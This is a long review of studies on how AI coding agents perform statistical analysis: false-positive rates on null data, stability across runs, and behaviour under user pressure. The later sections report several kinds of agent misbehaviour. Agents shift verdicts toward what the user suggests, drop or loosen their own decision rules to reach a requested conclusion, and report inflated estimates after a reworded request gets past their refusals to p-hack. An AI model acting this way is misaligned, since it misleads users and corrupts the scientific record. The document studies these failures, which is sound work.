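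*Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that the result can depend on which null data are used to set the threshold, and it does here. The simulated datasets are typical, while the 80 that Opus analyzed happened to contain extra misleading candidates. The adjusted test was therefore allowed to err on 36% of typical datasets, where Opus would probably have erred on fewer, so the comparison favors the test. Liu also tried setting the threshold on the same 80 datasets and got a different result. That alternative is imprecise with so few datasets, but some of the 10-point gap for Opus probably comes from the extra misleading candidates. With either threshold, Liu finds no clear advantage for any agent.

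The comparison also depends on the task. Each dataset contains at most one useful predictor, which is among the supplied candidates and has a linear effect on returns, so a routine regression suits the task well. An agent that can build new variables or combine several might do better on messier data.

Liu considered a forecaster who uses the agent's model after a positive verdict and the past average otherwise. With a true R² of 1%, this rule reduced the squared forecast error by an average of 0.16 to 0.17% for the commercial agents and 0.23% for the regression test, but increased it by 5.74% for Qwen. On the ordinary null datasets, following any of the four agents made forecasts worse on average.

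### Lenient standards or p-hacking

A false-positive rate of 34% could result from p-hacking or from a lenient significance threshold. An analyst who tests eight independent candidates at the 5% level and reports any success will be wrong on 1 − 0.95^8 = 34% of null datasets, and so will an analyst who runs one test and accepts any p-value below 0.34.

The stated probabilities suggest that the agents applied a lenient standard. Across 3,990 runs of the commercial agents, the verdict was positive exactly when the agent put its model's chance of beating the average at 50% or more. The agents acted as though Liu had asked whether success was more likely than not, which is a reasonable reading of a request for a model they "believe" will win. But this standard is much weaker than a 5% test. In the earlier batch, Opus put the chance of success at 25% or 30% before it saw any data. Moving from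 25% to 50% requires evidence only three times as likely if a model can succeed as if none can.

Nor did false positives come from especially long searches. Opus logged a median of six specifications before a false positive and five before a correct negative verdict on the same kinds of data. For Sol the median was seven in both cases, and for Terra it was 8.5 and 8. The agents weren't unaware of the problem, either. In the earlier batch, Opus mentioned multiple testing or data snooping in 93% of the runs that ended in a false positive. The figures were 23% for Sol and 41% for Terra, though OpenAI releases only summaries of its models' reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. (A keyword search produced these percentages, so they show that Opus raised the issue, not that it did anything about it.)

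The agents also failed by their own lenient standard, so leniency does not fully excuse them. If a positive verdict means "more likely than not", the chosen models should beat the average more than half the time in the 360 later months.

| | Mean stated probability after a positive verdict | Models that beat the average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 48% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 66% | 35% |
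| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 8% |

A failure in this table is not always a false positive. When the signal is weak, a model built on the right predictor can still forecast less accurately than the average, because the error in estimating β adds more to the forecast error than the signal removes. An agent that claims a 66% chance of success should have allowed for that possibility.

The agents' stated probabilities also add little to their verdicts. Liu predicted whether each agent's model would beat the average, first from the agent's verdict alone and then from the verdict and the stated probability together. Adding the probability improved the Brier score (the mean squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 0 or 1) by at most 0.005, and the intervals for the change all included zero.

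A stricter cut-off on the stated probability reduces false positives. If only probabilities of 60% or more had counted as positive, Opus would have had a false-positive rate of 5% and a detection rate of 50% at an R² of 1%. With a cut-off of 70%, Sol and Terra would each have had a false-positive rate of about 6%, with detection rates of 35% and 44%. But Liu chose these cut-offs after seeing the results, and the right cut-off differs between models, so a user could not rely on either for a new agent.

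### An explicit 5% rule

If the agents err because nobody told them how much evidence to require, telling them should help. Liu added a one-sentence instruction to use a 5% significance level, without saying which test to use. Each commercial agent then analyzed the 110 null datasets and the 80 with an R² of 1%.

False positives fell to between 0 and 3%. Detection also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. The starting figures for Sol and Terra come from new neutral runs that Liu used as a control. In the original runs, their detection rates were 57% and 84%. Terra's 13-point drop under unchanged instructions may be variation between runs, or OpenAI may have updated the model, since Liu could access it only under an undated name. The rule's effect is much larger than these differences between the original and control runs.

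The fall in false positives is the best evidence that leniency caused most of them. An agent that didn't know how to account for its own search could hardly have got below 5% just by being told the number. The agents could apply a strict standard but didn't when the instructions left the choice to them.

By the rough calculation above, a regression test with a 3% false-positive rate on null datasets would detect just under 40% of these signals, and one with a 1% rate would detect about 27%. Opus's 45% is as good as anyone could expect. Sol and Terra lost far more detections than a 5% standard requires. They may have used an inefficient test or demanded much stronger evidence than the rule required, and their verdicts fit both explanations. Many forecasters fit a model on the first half of the data and test it on the second half, which guards against overfitting but wastes information. In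 the earlier batch, two conventional procedures of this kind detected only 9% and 12% of signals with an R² of 1%.

Leaving the correction to the agent also makes it unpredictable. In *Inference after coding agents* (2026), coding agents worked on 100 null datasets and sometimes corrected their own p-values unprompted. The set of tests an agent corrected for varied with its analysis, and so was partly random. The agents' corrected p-values also revealed fewer true effects than a correction that ranks the agent's p-value against those from fresh runs of the same agent on null data.

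### Repeated returns and the held-out months

The earlier batch of datasets contained repeated sequences of returns, a flaw that affected Terra in particular. To make the simulated returns realistic, Liu had drawn their shocks in blocks from a pool of 758 values based on a real investment factor. Each series covered 1,060 months, so some shocks had to repeat. In a typical null series, 46% of the returns exactly matched an earlier one, and within a block, the shock after a repeated one was also the same as before. A program could therefore forecast the next return by finding the last time the current value had occurred and copying the return that followed it.

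Terra did so in 65 of its 900 runs on that batch. Sol did so once, and Opus never did. In the later months, some of Terra's lookup models explained up to 78% of the variance in returns, whereas the strongest planted signal explained 4%. Of Terra's 44 false positives on 70 null datasets, 22 came from these models. In one sense it is unfair to call these 22 results errors, because Terra was asked for a model that beats the average and built one, using a real pattern that Liu had accidentally put in the data.

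Without the lookup runs, Terra's false-positive rate on the earlier batch drops from 63% to 46%. That is close to its 44% in the main experiment, where Liu drew the shocks from a normal distribution and no value repeats. The agreement is some evidence that the high rate isn't an artefact. The fix makes the simulated returns less realistic, since normal shocks lack the extreme months and turbulent periods of real returns.

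The same flaw limits what a held-out test can do. In an exploratory analysis, Liu ignored the agents' verdicts and tested their submitted models on the 360 later months with the Clark–West test. For each month, the test computes

(r − r̄)² − [(r − r̂)² − (r̄ − r̂)²]

where r is the return, r̄ the past average and r̂ the model's forecast. The expression simplifies to 2(r − r̄)(r̂ − r̄). It is positive when the forecast and the return fall on the same side of the past average, and the test asks whether its mean is significantly above zero.

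In the main experiment, this rule gave false positives in at most 5% of null datasets for every agent, including Qwen. At an R² of 1%, it detected only 25 to 28% of the signals for the commercial agents. Some of these misses are unavoidable, because even a forecaster who knew the true β would pass a one-sided 5% test only about 60% of the time. The expected t-statistic over 360 months would be √(360 × 0.01) = 1.9. The agents pass less often because they have to estimate their models and often pick the wrong predictor or none. Thirty years of held-out monthly data is also more than most researchers can spare.

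The same test gave false positives in 34% of Terra's null datasets in the earlier batch, because the repeated sequences also appeared in the later months. A held-out period can expose patterns that exist only in the data used for fitting, but not a fault that runs through the whole dataset.

### A sentence about earlier research

Liu also tested whether the agents' standards depend on what the user seems to expect. Each agent analyzed 160 datasets from the earlier batch, 40 of them null, under three conditions: with neutral instructions, with the added sentence "Prior research indicates a genuine timing signal exists in this data", and with an added sentence saying that earlier research made success very unlikely. The table gives the share of positive verdicts across all 160 datasets.

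| | Sceptical sentence | Neutral | Optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34% | 68% | 87% |

The verdict changed with the sentence in 50 of the 160 datasets for Opus, 74 for Sol and 100 for Terra, nearly always in the direction the sentence suggested. On the null datasets, the optimistic sentence raised the false positive rate from 15% to 32% for Opus and from 15% to 57% for Sol.

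Some of this is rational. Earlier findings are evidence, and a careful analyst who trusts the user should need less from the data when others have already found a signal. But when a user tells Sol that a signal exists and Sol agrees, its verdict partly repeats the user's own claim. A user who treats that verdict as independent confirmation counts the earlier research twice. In the null datasets, the earlier findings were also false, and the agents' data were too weak to show this.

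These numbers have the same flaw as the earlier batch. The flaw probably raised Terra's rates under all three sets of instructions, but it is unlikely to explain the shifts for Opus and Sol, which almost never used the repeated values.

### Running the same analysis again

Running an agent repeatedly on the same data shows how much its verdict depends on its own randomness. Liu had each agent analyze 40 datasets three times each under neutral instructions. 20 of the datasets were null, and the other 20 had an R² of 1%.

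| | All three verdicts agree, null | All three verdicts agree, R² = 1% | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 85% | 12% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 85% | 70% | 15% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 70% | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45% | 15% | 47% |

Two coin tosses disagree half the time, so Qwen's verdicts are close to chance. For the other agents, Liu estimates that differences between runs on the same data account for 26% (Opus) to 46% (Terra) of the variation in verdicts at a given signal strength. The rest comes from differences between datasets. A user could reduce some of the noise by running an agent several times and taking the majority verdict, but this would not remove most of Opus's false positives, because the same chance correlations are present in every run.

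### How far the rates carry over

The study is a preprint by a single author, and the replication package is not yet public. Liu finalized the main hypotheses and analysis code before each set of runs, but recorded them in a private repository rather than a public registry. Liu added the comparison at equal false-positive rates after the results were known.

The rates were also measured with one particular set of instructions and tools. While developing the experiment, Liu used instances of Claude Code in place of the final agent. They gave no false positives on 11 null datasets and detected 4 of 12 signals with an R² of 1%, while Opus had a false positive rate of 15% and a detection rate of 61% on the earlier batch. Eleven clean results are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%, so the difference doesn't prove that the setup matters, but a user should not expect 34% from Opus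 in a different setup.

Some evidence from outside finance also suggests that agents make fewer unsupported claims when they have to commit to a standard of evidence. In *HydroMind* (2026), a language model studied four questions about models of river flow and rainfall under three setups and made 84 claims. With general-purpose tools, 30% of its claims failed a recheck, and all of the failed claims presented a difference as definite when it could have been random variation. With specialized modelling tools, 20% failed. When the agent also had to write down its criteria for accepting a result before it saw the final results, 5% failed. The study had no null datasets, so these are not false-positive rates.

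## Shuffled versions of published datasets

Unlike Liu's simulated returns, published datasets often come with questions and column names that give an agent reason to expect a particular answer. Rewolinski and colleagues gave an agent 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, along with copies in which they had shuffled every column. They compared the agent's answers on the real and shuffled data, and checked whether it reached the same answer when it repeated an analysis.

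The datasets come from *BLADE*, a benchmark for data-analysis agents. Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) took its 12 datasets and questions from published research, favoring ones that later papers or statistics textbooks had reanalyzed, since these allow many defensible analyses. Rewolinski and colleagues left out one dataset because its question, about the number of fish that visitors catch per hour, has no yes-or-no answer.

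### The answer scale and the five changes

The agent was GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model older than the ones Liu tested. It received a data file, a description of the columns and the question, and had to return an explanation and a whole-number score from 0 ("no") to 100 ("yes"). Its instructions were to take statistical significance into account and to answer "no" if evidence of a relationship was lacking. Liu's neutral instructions included no such guidance, but in both cases the agent had to choose its own threshold.

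Every run also included one of five changes that should not alter a competent analyst's answer:

- extra columns that have nothing to do with the question
- generic column names, such as "feature1"
- the existing column names, randomly reassigned among the columns
- an opening statement of strong belief that the answer is "yes"
- an opening statement of strong belief that the answer is "no"

With 20 runs per change, each dataset produced 100 answers on the real data and 100 on shuffled data, or 2,200 answers across all datasets. The changes come from a general data science framework that *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* (Rewolinski and Yu, 2025) applies to work with AI. Under this framework, a conclusion is trustworthy only if it still holds after reasonable changes to the data and the analysis.

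Renaming columns may not be harmless. *From Residuals to Reasons* (2026) describes a system in which a language model corrects the predictions of a linear model. On one protein dataset, the system explained 65% of the variance in the outcome with the true column names, 57% with anonymous names and 49% with permuted names. If two yes-or-no columns swap names, an analyst may be unable to tell from the values. GPT-5.2-Codex handled reassigned names well in at least one dataset, on whether instructors' looks affect their student ratings. Its 100 answers had a standard deviation of only 3.5 points, so the average of the 20 runs with reassigned names was within 9 points of the average of the other 80.

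The leading statements seem to have mattered less than Liu's sentence about earlier research. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variance in answers in every dataset, and about 2.5% overall. Even with a share this small, the average answers after the positive and negative statements in the mortgage dataset could still have differed by up to 13 points.

### The Yes check and the Overlap check

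The Yes check tests whether the agent's average answer on the real data is reliably above 50, the middle of the scale. Rewolinski and colleagues draw 100 answers with replacement from the 100 real-data answers, calculate their average, and repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages at or below 50, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly zero. The dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

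The Overlap check compares the answers on real data with those on shuffled data. Rewolinski and colleagues smooth each set of 100 answers into a density curve, f_real or f_null, and calculate the area that lies under both:

OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here x runs from 0 to 100. The overlap is 0 if the curves have no area in common and 1 if they are identical. Suppose 70% of the answers on shuffled data fall between 0 and 25 and 30% between 26 and 50. On the real data, 5% fall between 0 and 25, 20% between 26 and 50, and 75% above 50. The two sets share 5% in the lowest range and 20% in the next, so the overlap is about 0.25. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2, a cut-off that the user can change.

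In the mortgage dataset, for example, the question is whether an applicant's gender affects the bank's decision. Answers on the real data average 53.5 with a standard deviation of 16.4, so the standard error is 16.4/√100 = 1.64 and the average is 2.1 standard errors above 50. Resampling gives p = 0.023, and the dataset passes the Yes check. Answers on the shuffled data average 29.8 with a standard deviation of 5.8. The overlap is 0.102, so the dataset also passes the Overlap check.

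An agent that always answered 80 would pass the Yes check but have an overlap of 1. An agent that answered around 40 on real data and 10 on shuffled data would pass only the Overlap check. Rewolinski and colleagues interpret that result as some signal, but too little for a "yes".

### Results on the 11 datasets

| Question | Shuffled data, mean (SD) | Real data, mean (SD) | Overlap | Checks passed |
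|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 (5.7) | 69.9 (3.5) | 0.000 | both |
| Do humans lose more teeth during life than other primates? | 26.5 (16.5) | 93.9 (6.6) | 0.019 | both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how well chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 (10.9) | 70.0 (6.7) | 0.069 | both |
| Do soccer players with darker skin get more red cards? | 23.2 (5.4) | 64.3 (9.8) | 0.052 | both |
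| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 (5.8) | 53.5 (16.4) | 0.102 | both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 (11.1) | 55.8 (19.9) | 0.280 | Yes check |
| Do group size and location affect which capuchin group wins a contest? | 24.5 (4.4) | 29.9 (5.1) | 0.540 | neither |
| Do feminine hurricane names lead people to take fewer precautions? | 21.1 (4.7) | 27.6 (9.0) | 0.549 | neither |
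| Does a browser's Reader View help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 (5.3) | 21.4 (10.4) | 0.681 | neither |
| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 (19.1) | 20.5 (14.8) | 0.746 | neither |
| Does children's social learning vary with culture and age? | 31.9 (19.7) | 34.5 (16.6) | 0.842 | neither |

Five datasets pass both checks and six fail at least one. For the five that fail both, the agent leaned towards "no" on the real data, which may be correct or may mean that it missed an effect. *Interaction Location Outweighs the Competitive Advantage of Numerical Superiority in Cebus capucinus* (Crofoot, Gilby and colleagues, 2008) found that each extra member raises a capuchin group's odds of winning by 10%, and that each 100 meters from the center of its home range lowers them by 31%. The agent's average answer on these data was 29.9.

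The agent's answers on the social-learning dataset also disagree with the published study. They were nearly the same for the real and shuffled data, but *The development of human social learning across seven societies* (Van Leeuwen, Cohen and colleagues, 2018) reported that children's reliance on others changes with age in ways that differ between cultures (p = 0.010), and that children in the middle of the age range follow the majority least (p = 0.036). These p-values are only moderately strong evidence, so it isn't clear whether the agent or the study is wrong. For Reader View, the published result doesn't quite match the question. *The Impact of Web Browser Reader Views on Reading Speed* (2019) found an average 5% increase in reading speed among 391 participants, only 42 of whom reported a diagnosis of dyslexia. These results don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows the true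 answers in the real datasets.

GPT-5.2-Codex may also have seen the datasets, or papers about them, in training. Memory alone can't explain its result on instructors' looks, because an agent answering from memory would also have said "yes" to the shuffled data, where the average was 7.2. But memory could have helped the agent choose a good analysis for the real data. It could also have led the agent towards "no" on the hurricane question, because other researchers published objections to the original claim.

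In each of the 11 datasets, at least one of the 100 real-data runs ended in a "yes", so a user who ran the agent once could have gotten a "yes" to any of the questions. Rewolinski and colleagues tested how many runs it takes to avoid this by classifying each dataset again from random subsets of its runs. For eight datasets, subsets of five to ten runs gave the same classification as the full set more than 95% of the time. The soccer dataset needed about 15 runs. For the school dataset, subsets of fewer than about 50 runs agreed with the full set less than half the time.

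The mortgage classification did not settle until about 100 runs, but this does not show that 100 runs are enough, because the full set of 100 is the reference. If the true average is 53.5, a fresh batch of 100 would pass the Yes check only about two times in three. With very small batches, p can be low even when the answers are unstable. If an agent runs twice and both answers are above 50, every resampled average is also above 50, so p is 0.0001.

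### Mortgages and schools

The mortgage and school datasets have similar averages on real data (53.5 and 55.8), and both pass the Yes check, but only the mortgage dataset passes the Overlap check. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that the mortgage answer is grounded in the data, while the school answer may not be.

The evidence for this contrast is thin. Normal curves with the means and standard deviations in the table would overlap by about 0.24 for mortgages and 0.20 for schools, the reverse of the reported order. The difference between 0.102 and 0.280 therefore comes from the detailed shapes of the two sets of answers, which 100 runs establish only roughly. The classification also depends on the cut-off, since both datasets would fail at 0.1 and pass at 0.3. *Inference after coding agents* instead uses reruns on null data to correct an agent's p-value. In tests of placebo treatments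 on data from three real studies, this correction gave false positives 5.9% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

An agent can fail the Overlap check because it answers "yes" whatever the data contain, as Copilot did with Kucharski's identical survey responses, or because its answers on the real data are inconsistent. With the school data, the agent usually found no effect after shuffling, and its average answer was 17.3, a firm "no". Most of the overlap arises because some runs on the real data also ended in a low score. This inconsistency is a good reason to distrust a single answer. None of the 11 datasets has a high average on both the real and shuffled data.

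Passing both checks can show that the agent responded to an association in the data, but not that it identified the cause, because the shuffled copies contain no confounding. Suppose women in the mortgage data applied with lower incomes, and banks rejected low-income applicants regardless of gender. An agent that ignored income would find a difference between men and women in the real data and none in the shuffled data, so it would pass both checks with the wrong answer.

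### How often shuffled data drew a "yes"

Rewolinski and colleagues report the average and standard deviation of the answers on shuffled data, rather than the number above 50. These figures still set an upper limit on the false-positive rate. By Cantelli's inequality, the share of answers that lie k or more points above the average is at most

s² / (s² + k²)

where s is the standard deviation. The lowest "yes" is 51. For the shuffled school data, k is 51 − 17.3 = 33.7 and s is 11.1, so at most 10% of the answers can have been a "yes".

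The limit is 10% or lower for seven datasets, 22% for nut cracking, 31% for tooth loss, 46% for affairs and 52% for social learning. Across all 1,100 runs on shuffled data, the agent said "yes" at most 17% of the time. The true rate is probably well below this, since only an unusual pattern of answers would reach the limit in every dataset. The same formula helps interpret the single-run result, because it shows that a "yes" was possible on the real capuchin data, but in no more than five of the 100 runs.

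Liu's four agents had false-positive rates of 16 to 44% on data with no signal. The instruction to consider significance may help explain the lower rate here, since a 5% rule nearly eliminated false positives in Liu's experiment. But the model, data and task also differed, and Liu's agents varied widely even on the same data. The average rate here also doesn't measure the error rate for a plain question about an otherwise intact file, because a fifth of the runs on shuffled data opened with a statement of strong belief in "yes", another fifth opened with a statement of strong belief in "no", and all the rest had altered columns.

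### Misread p-values and favorable tests

Rewolinski and colleagues say the vast majority of "yes" answers on shuffled data occur because the agent either misunderstands statistical significance or tries several tests and bases its answer on the most favorable one. They illustrate each fault with two runs, all from the four datasets where false positives could have been common.

In a shuffled copy of the data on affairs, 25.7% of the people without children had had an affair in the past year, compared with 24.7% of those with children. The agent calculated p = 0.78 for this difference and p = 0.87 in a regression with control variables. It nevertheless concluded that the data provided evidence that people with children have fewer affairs, and answered 80. Rewolinski and colleagues suggest that it read high p-values as strong evidence. Alternatively, it may have relied only on the direction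 of the difference, which happened to match the question. Chance alone would satisfy either standard about half the time.

The run on tooth loss ended with a score of 60. Humans had lost 5.4% of their teeth, compared with 6.5% for chimpanzees, 5.2% for baboons and 4.4% for orangutans. None of the differences was significant, and the one with the lowest p-value (0.078) was in the wrong direction, with chimpanzees losing more teeth than humans.

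An agent can more easily anchor on a favorable test when a question has several parts. On the shuffled social-learning data, the agent fitted one model of whether children copied others and another of whether they followed the majority. Each model had one coefficient for age and seven for differences among eight sites. The smallest p-value for a site coefficient was about 0.006. The agent took this as strong evidence of cultural variation and answered 70, although it had found no reliable effect of age and no differences between sites in whether children copied others. After Bonferroni correction for all 16 coefficients, the smallest site p-value is about 0.10.

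The nut-cracking example is less clear-cut. The agent first fitted a Poisson model, rightly rejected it because the counts varied too much, and fitted a negative binomial model instead. In that model, males cracked nuts at half the rate of females (p = 0.012), while age and help had no significant effect. No effect was significant in an ordinary regression. The agent answered 60, a "weak yes". Correcting for the three tests in the negative binomial model gives p = 0.036, which is still significant, but including the three from the ordinary regression gives 0.072, which is not. A careful analyst could have made the same mistake, partly because the shuffle happened to produce an apparent difference between the sexes.

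In all four runs, the explanation included the evidence against the "yes". A reader with statistical training could have spotted the problem from the explanation without seeing the code, but not from the score alone.

### Planted signals and a stricter null

Rewolinski and colleagues tested the checks on their simulated outcomes, where the correct answer was known. The signal made up 0, 1 or 10% of the variance, and the agent analyzed each version 25 times. With no signal, all 11 datasets failed both checks. As the signal grew, the answers generally rose and the overlap with the shuffled data fell, though not steadily in every dataset.

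The versions with no signal partly address the concern about shuffling every column, because the predictors keep their usual correlations. The agent still did not reliably favour "yes". However, the simulated outcome follows a normal distribution, so a mortgage decision becomes a decimal number instead of an approval or a rejection, which might make an agent suspicious. The simulation also preserves no link between the predictors and the outcome, so it can't test whether the agent would mistake the effect of one predictor for that of another.

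Rewolinski and colleagues also made the Overlap check stricter by replacing the shuffled data with the simulated data that had a 1% signal. Ruling out an effect of exactly zero doesn't show that the effect is large enough to act on. A school deciding whether to hire more teachers, for example, needs to know that the benefit justifies the cost. The soccer and mortgage datasets no longer passed both checks, because the agent's average answer was above 50 even with this weak signal.

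We would expect this from an agent that follows significance tests. In a dataset of 10,000 rows, a predictor that explains 1% of the variance has a t-statistic of about √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, far above the usual threshold of 1.96. A "yes" is then correct, but it is little evidence that the effect matters in practice.

### Why repeated runs disagree

Rewolinski and colleagues used a different agent, which comes with the BLADE benchmark, to see where repeated analyses diverge. They ran it on ten of the datasets and had a language model rate how similar the runs were at each step. The runs agreed most on the independent variables, which usually follow from the question. They differed more in their control variables and statistical models, and most of all in the conclusion, where the agent has to weigh conflicting results. Randomly reassigning the column names tended to disrupt the conclusion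 the most. The changes made the answers more variable but did not push them towards any one alternative.

Running an agent 100 times is expensive, so Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether a second agent could recognize an unstable answer from the code and conclusion of a single run. The second agent estimated how many of 100 slightly different analyses would give a higher score. The rank correlation between its estimates and the actual share of runs that scored higher was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data. Most estimates fell between 30 and 70.

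The low correlation on shuffled data is particularly concerning. An answer of 80 on the shuffled affairs data is well above the average of 30.5, and its explanation includes a p-value of 0.87, which is an obvious warning. A competent reviewer should therefore have expected very few higher scores. The reviewing agent was not allowed to run analyses, and might have done better if it could have checked a few alternatives.

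### Scores for 29 human reports

Human analysts also disagree when they work on the same data. In an earlier study, 29 teams independently analyzed the soccer dataset to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Rewolinski and colleagues had three data scientists score each team's report on the 0–100 scale, then averaged the three scores. Of the human analyses, 76% scored above 50, compared with 86% of the agent's. The agent's answers clustered tightly around 70 and 40, while the human scores were spread more evenly.

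The difference between 76% and 86% could easily be chance. With only 29 reports, a 95% Wilson interval for the human share runs from 58 to 88%. The conditions also differed. The agent scored its own conclusions, and it worked with altered columns or leading statements that the human teams did not have. Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that much of the instability comes from the ambiguity of the task itself. The comparison supports this for the soccer question, but only on the real data. The 29 teams did not analyze shuffled copies, so the comparison can't show whether people would have answered "yes" on those copies less often than the agent did.

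## Published null results and pressure from the user

Researchers often hope for a particular answer, and an agent that is careful under neutral instructions may still produce that answer when the user asks for it. Two experiments from 2026 tested this on published null results, where an agent has as much freedom to try different analyses as a working researcher would.

### Four papers under rising pressure

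In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher and colleagues (2026) gave two agents the data from four political science papers with null or near-null results. Each paper used a different research design. The agents were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI's counterpart, Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, the model that Rewolinski and colleagues tested. Asher and colleagues framed the research in two ways and applied four levels of pressure to find a significant result. They ran 640 sessions, or ten for each of the 64 combinations of paper, framing, pressure and agent if they spread the sessions evenly.

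In *Reporting Under Pressure*, Balani and Panda (2026) write that both agents' estimates stayed stable under ordinary instructions and when the user openly asked for significant results. The agents refused such requests as scientific misconduct. However, one reworded request got past the refusals, and the agents then searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates. The inflation was larger in designs with more analytic flexibility. Because the refusals depended on the wording of the request, a test with a single blunt prompt would have made both agents look safer than they were.

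A rough calculation shows why the design matters so much. Suppose that the estimates from different specifications of a null dataset scatter around zero with standard deviation τ. If they were independent and normally distributed, the largest of 20 would average about 1.9τ and the largest of 100 about 2.5τ. Searching five times as long adds only a third to the best estimate, while doubling τ doubles it. (Real specifications overlap, so the best estimate is usually smaller than this.)

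In a randomized experiment, τ tends to be small because random assignment leaves the control variables nearly unrelated to the treatment, so adding or dropping them hardly changes the estimate. When people or countries end up in the treated group for their own reasons, each set of controls removes a different part of the difference between the groups, and τ can be large.

### One question, 20 runs per agent

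In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) recorded the agents' verdicts as well as their estimates on whether more immigration reduces public support for social policy. Brady and Finnigan had found no clear effect in 2014, and 73 teams of human researchers later tested the same hypothesis on a common dataset.

The data come from the International Social Survey Programme, which surveys attitudes in many countries. They cover support for government action on jobs, unemployment, income differences, old age, housing and health. Analysts can study these six topics separately or combine them into a scale. They can measure immigration as the foreign-born share of a country's population (the stock) or as net migration into the country (the flow). They also have to choose the countries, survey years, controls and statistical model.

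Claude Code, now running Claude Opus 4.7, and Codex, running GPT-5.5, each analyzed the data 20 times under neutral instructions. Each run produced a written plan, code, a table of all its estimates and a conclusion. Alizadeh and colleagues ran each agent another 20 times with a confirmatory prompt, which told it to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis. They then classified each conclusion by hand as "support" or "lack of support".

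| | Conclusions of "support" | Estimates significant in the hypothesized direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 2 of 20 | 18.7% |
| Claude Code, confirmatory | 18 of 20 | 26.0% |
| Codex, neutral | 3 of 20 | 23.4% |
| Codex, confirmatory | 5 of 20 | 24.7% |

Claude Code's verdicts went from 10% to 90% support, while its estimates changed little. Alizadeh and colleagues' 95% intervals for these two rates extend below 0% and above 100%, which is impossible for a share. Wilson intervals are 3% to 30% and 70% to 97%, so the difference is still far too large to be chance. By contrast, telling the agents that they believed immigration reduces support, without asking for a result, produced only 5 and 4 verdicts of support.

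Codex seems to have resisted the confirmatory prompt, but 20 runs are weak evidence of that. A 95% interval for the change in its verdicts ranges from a fall of about 15 percentage points to a rise of about 34.

The evidence that Claude Code's estimates stayed the same is also weaker than it looks, because the intervals for 18.7% and 26.0% overlap and a moderate real increase is possible. The agent used clustered standard errors, which allow for similarity among observations from the same group, in 36% of its models under neutral instructions and in 20% under the confirmatory prompt. As the placebo laws showed, ignoring such similarity makes noise look significant, so this change could explain part of the increase. Even so, 18 of the 20 conclusions under the confirmatory prompt supported the hypothesis, although about three quarters of the estimates did not.

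### From the plan to the conclusion

A decision rule specifies how to draw one conclusion from many estimates. One of Claude Code's plans, for example, required at least four of the six attitude measures to show a significant negative effect. Alizadeh and colleagues counted how often the agent wrote such rules and how often it used them.

| Claude Code, number of runs out of 20 | Neutral | Confirmatory |
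|---|---|---|
| Plan contains an explicit decision rule | 11 | 8 |
| Rule requires a minimum number of significant results | 6 | 2 |
| Conclusion quotes the rule from the plan | 10 | 2 |
| Verdict is "support" | 2 | 18 |

(They give the first figure as 12 in another passage.)

Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided rules rather than loosening them. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule in the plan ended in support, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one.

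But missing rules can't explain most of the change. The number of plans with a rule fell only from 11 under neutral instructions to eight under the confirmatory prompt, which could easily be chance. If 10 to 12 of the 18 verdicts of support came from runs without a rule, the other six to eight came from the eight runs with one. Under neutral instructions, none of the 11 runs with a rule ended in support. The confirmatory prompt therefore changed the verdict even when the agent had written down a rule.

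The larger loss came between the plan and the conclusion. Under neutral instructions, almost as many conclusions quoted a decision rule as there were plans with one. Under the confirmatory prompt, at least six of the eight runs with a rule did not quote it in the conclusion. *AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, an earlier draft of the paper, treats the decision rule and its application as separate steps. That division fits these counts better than the final version's single "verdict layer".

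The agent visibly relaxed its standard in three runs. In one, it adopted a new rule after seeing the results and concluded that the data supported the hypothesis because 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the expected direction. Those estimates came from overlapping respondents and countries, so a chance pattern in a few countries could tilt nearly all of them the same way. If each direction were an independent coin toss, at least 16 would agree with the hypothesis only about once in 1,500 tries. In another run, the agent planned to test the combined scale, but when that test was not significant, it used a looser count of individual results instead. In the third, it raised the significance threshold to accept a p-value of 0.10.

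Codex's results are further evidence against the idea that missing rules caused the change. None of its 20 neutral plans contained an explicit decision rule, yet 17 of those runs found no support. Under the confirmatory prompt, three plans had a rule. In five confirmatory runs, compared with one neutral run, Codex used a rule that accepts a significant negative effect of either the stock or the flow of immigration, which gives two chances for a false positive instead of one. It never relaxed the significance threshold to 0.10.

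### More specifications to choose from

Alizadeh and colleagues also wanted to know whether agents would make research more uniform. If many researchers delegate their analyses to the same few models, those analyses might all reflect the same choices and contain the same mistakes. They compared the neutral runs with 20 of the 73 human teams, chosen at random.

| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
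|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications in total | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Fewest and most in one team or run | 1 and 54 | 14 and 107 | 2 and 58 |
| Estimates whose 95% interval includes zero | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Median similarity of two specifications in the group | about 0.45 | about 0.45 | 0.70 |

The last row uses the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of choices two specifications share divided by the number that at least one of them includes. Identical specifications score 1. Alizadeh and colleagues calculated it from 174 possible choices.

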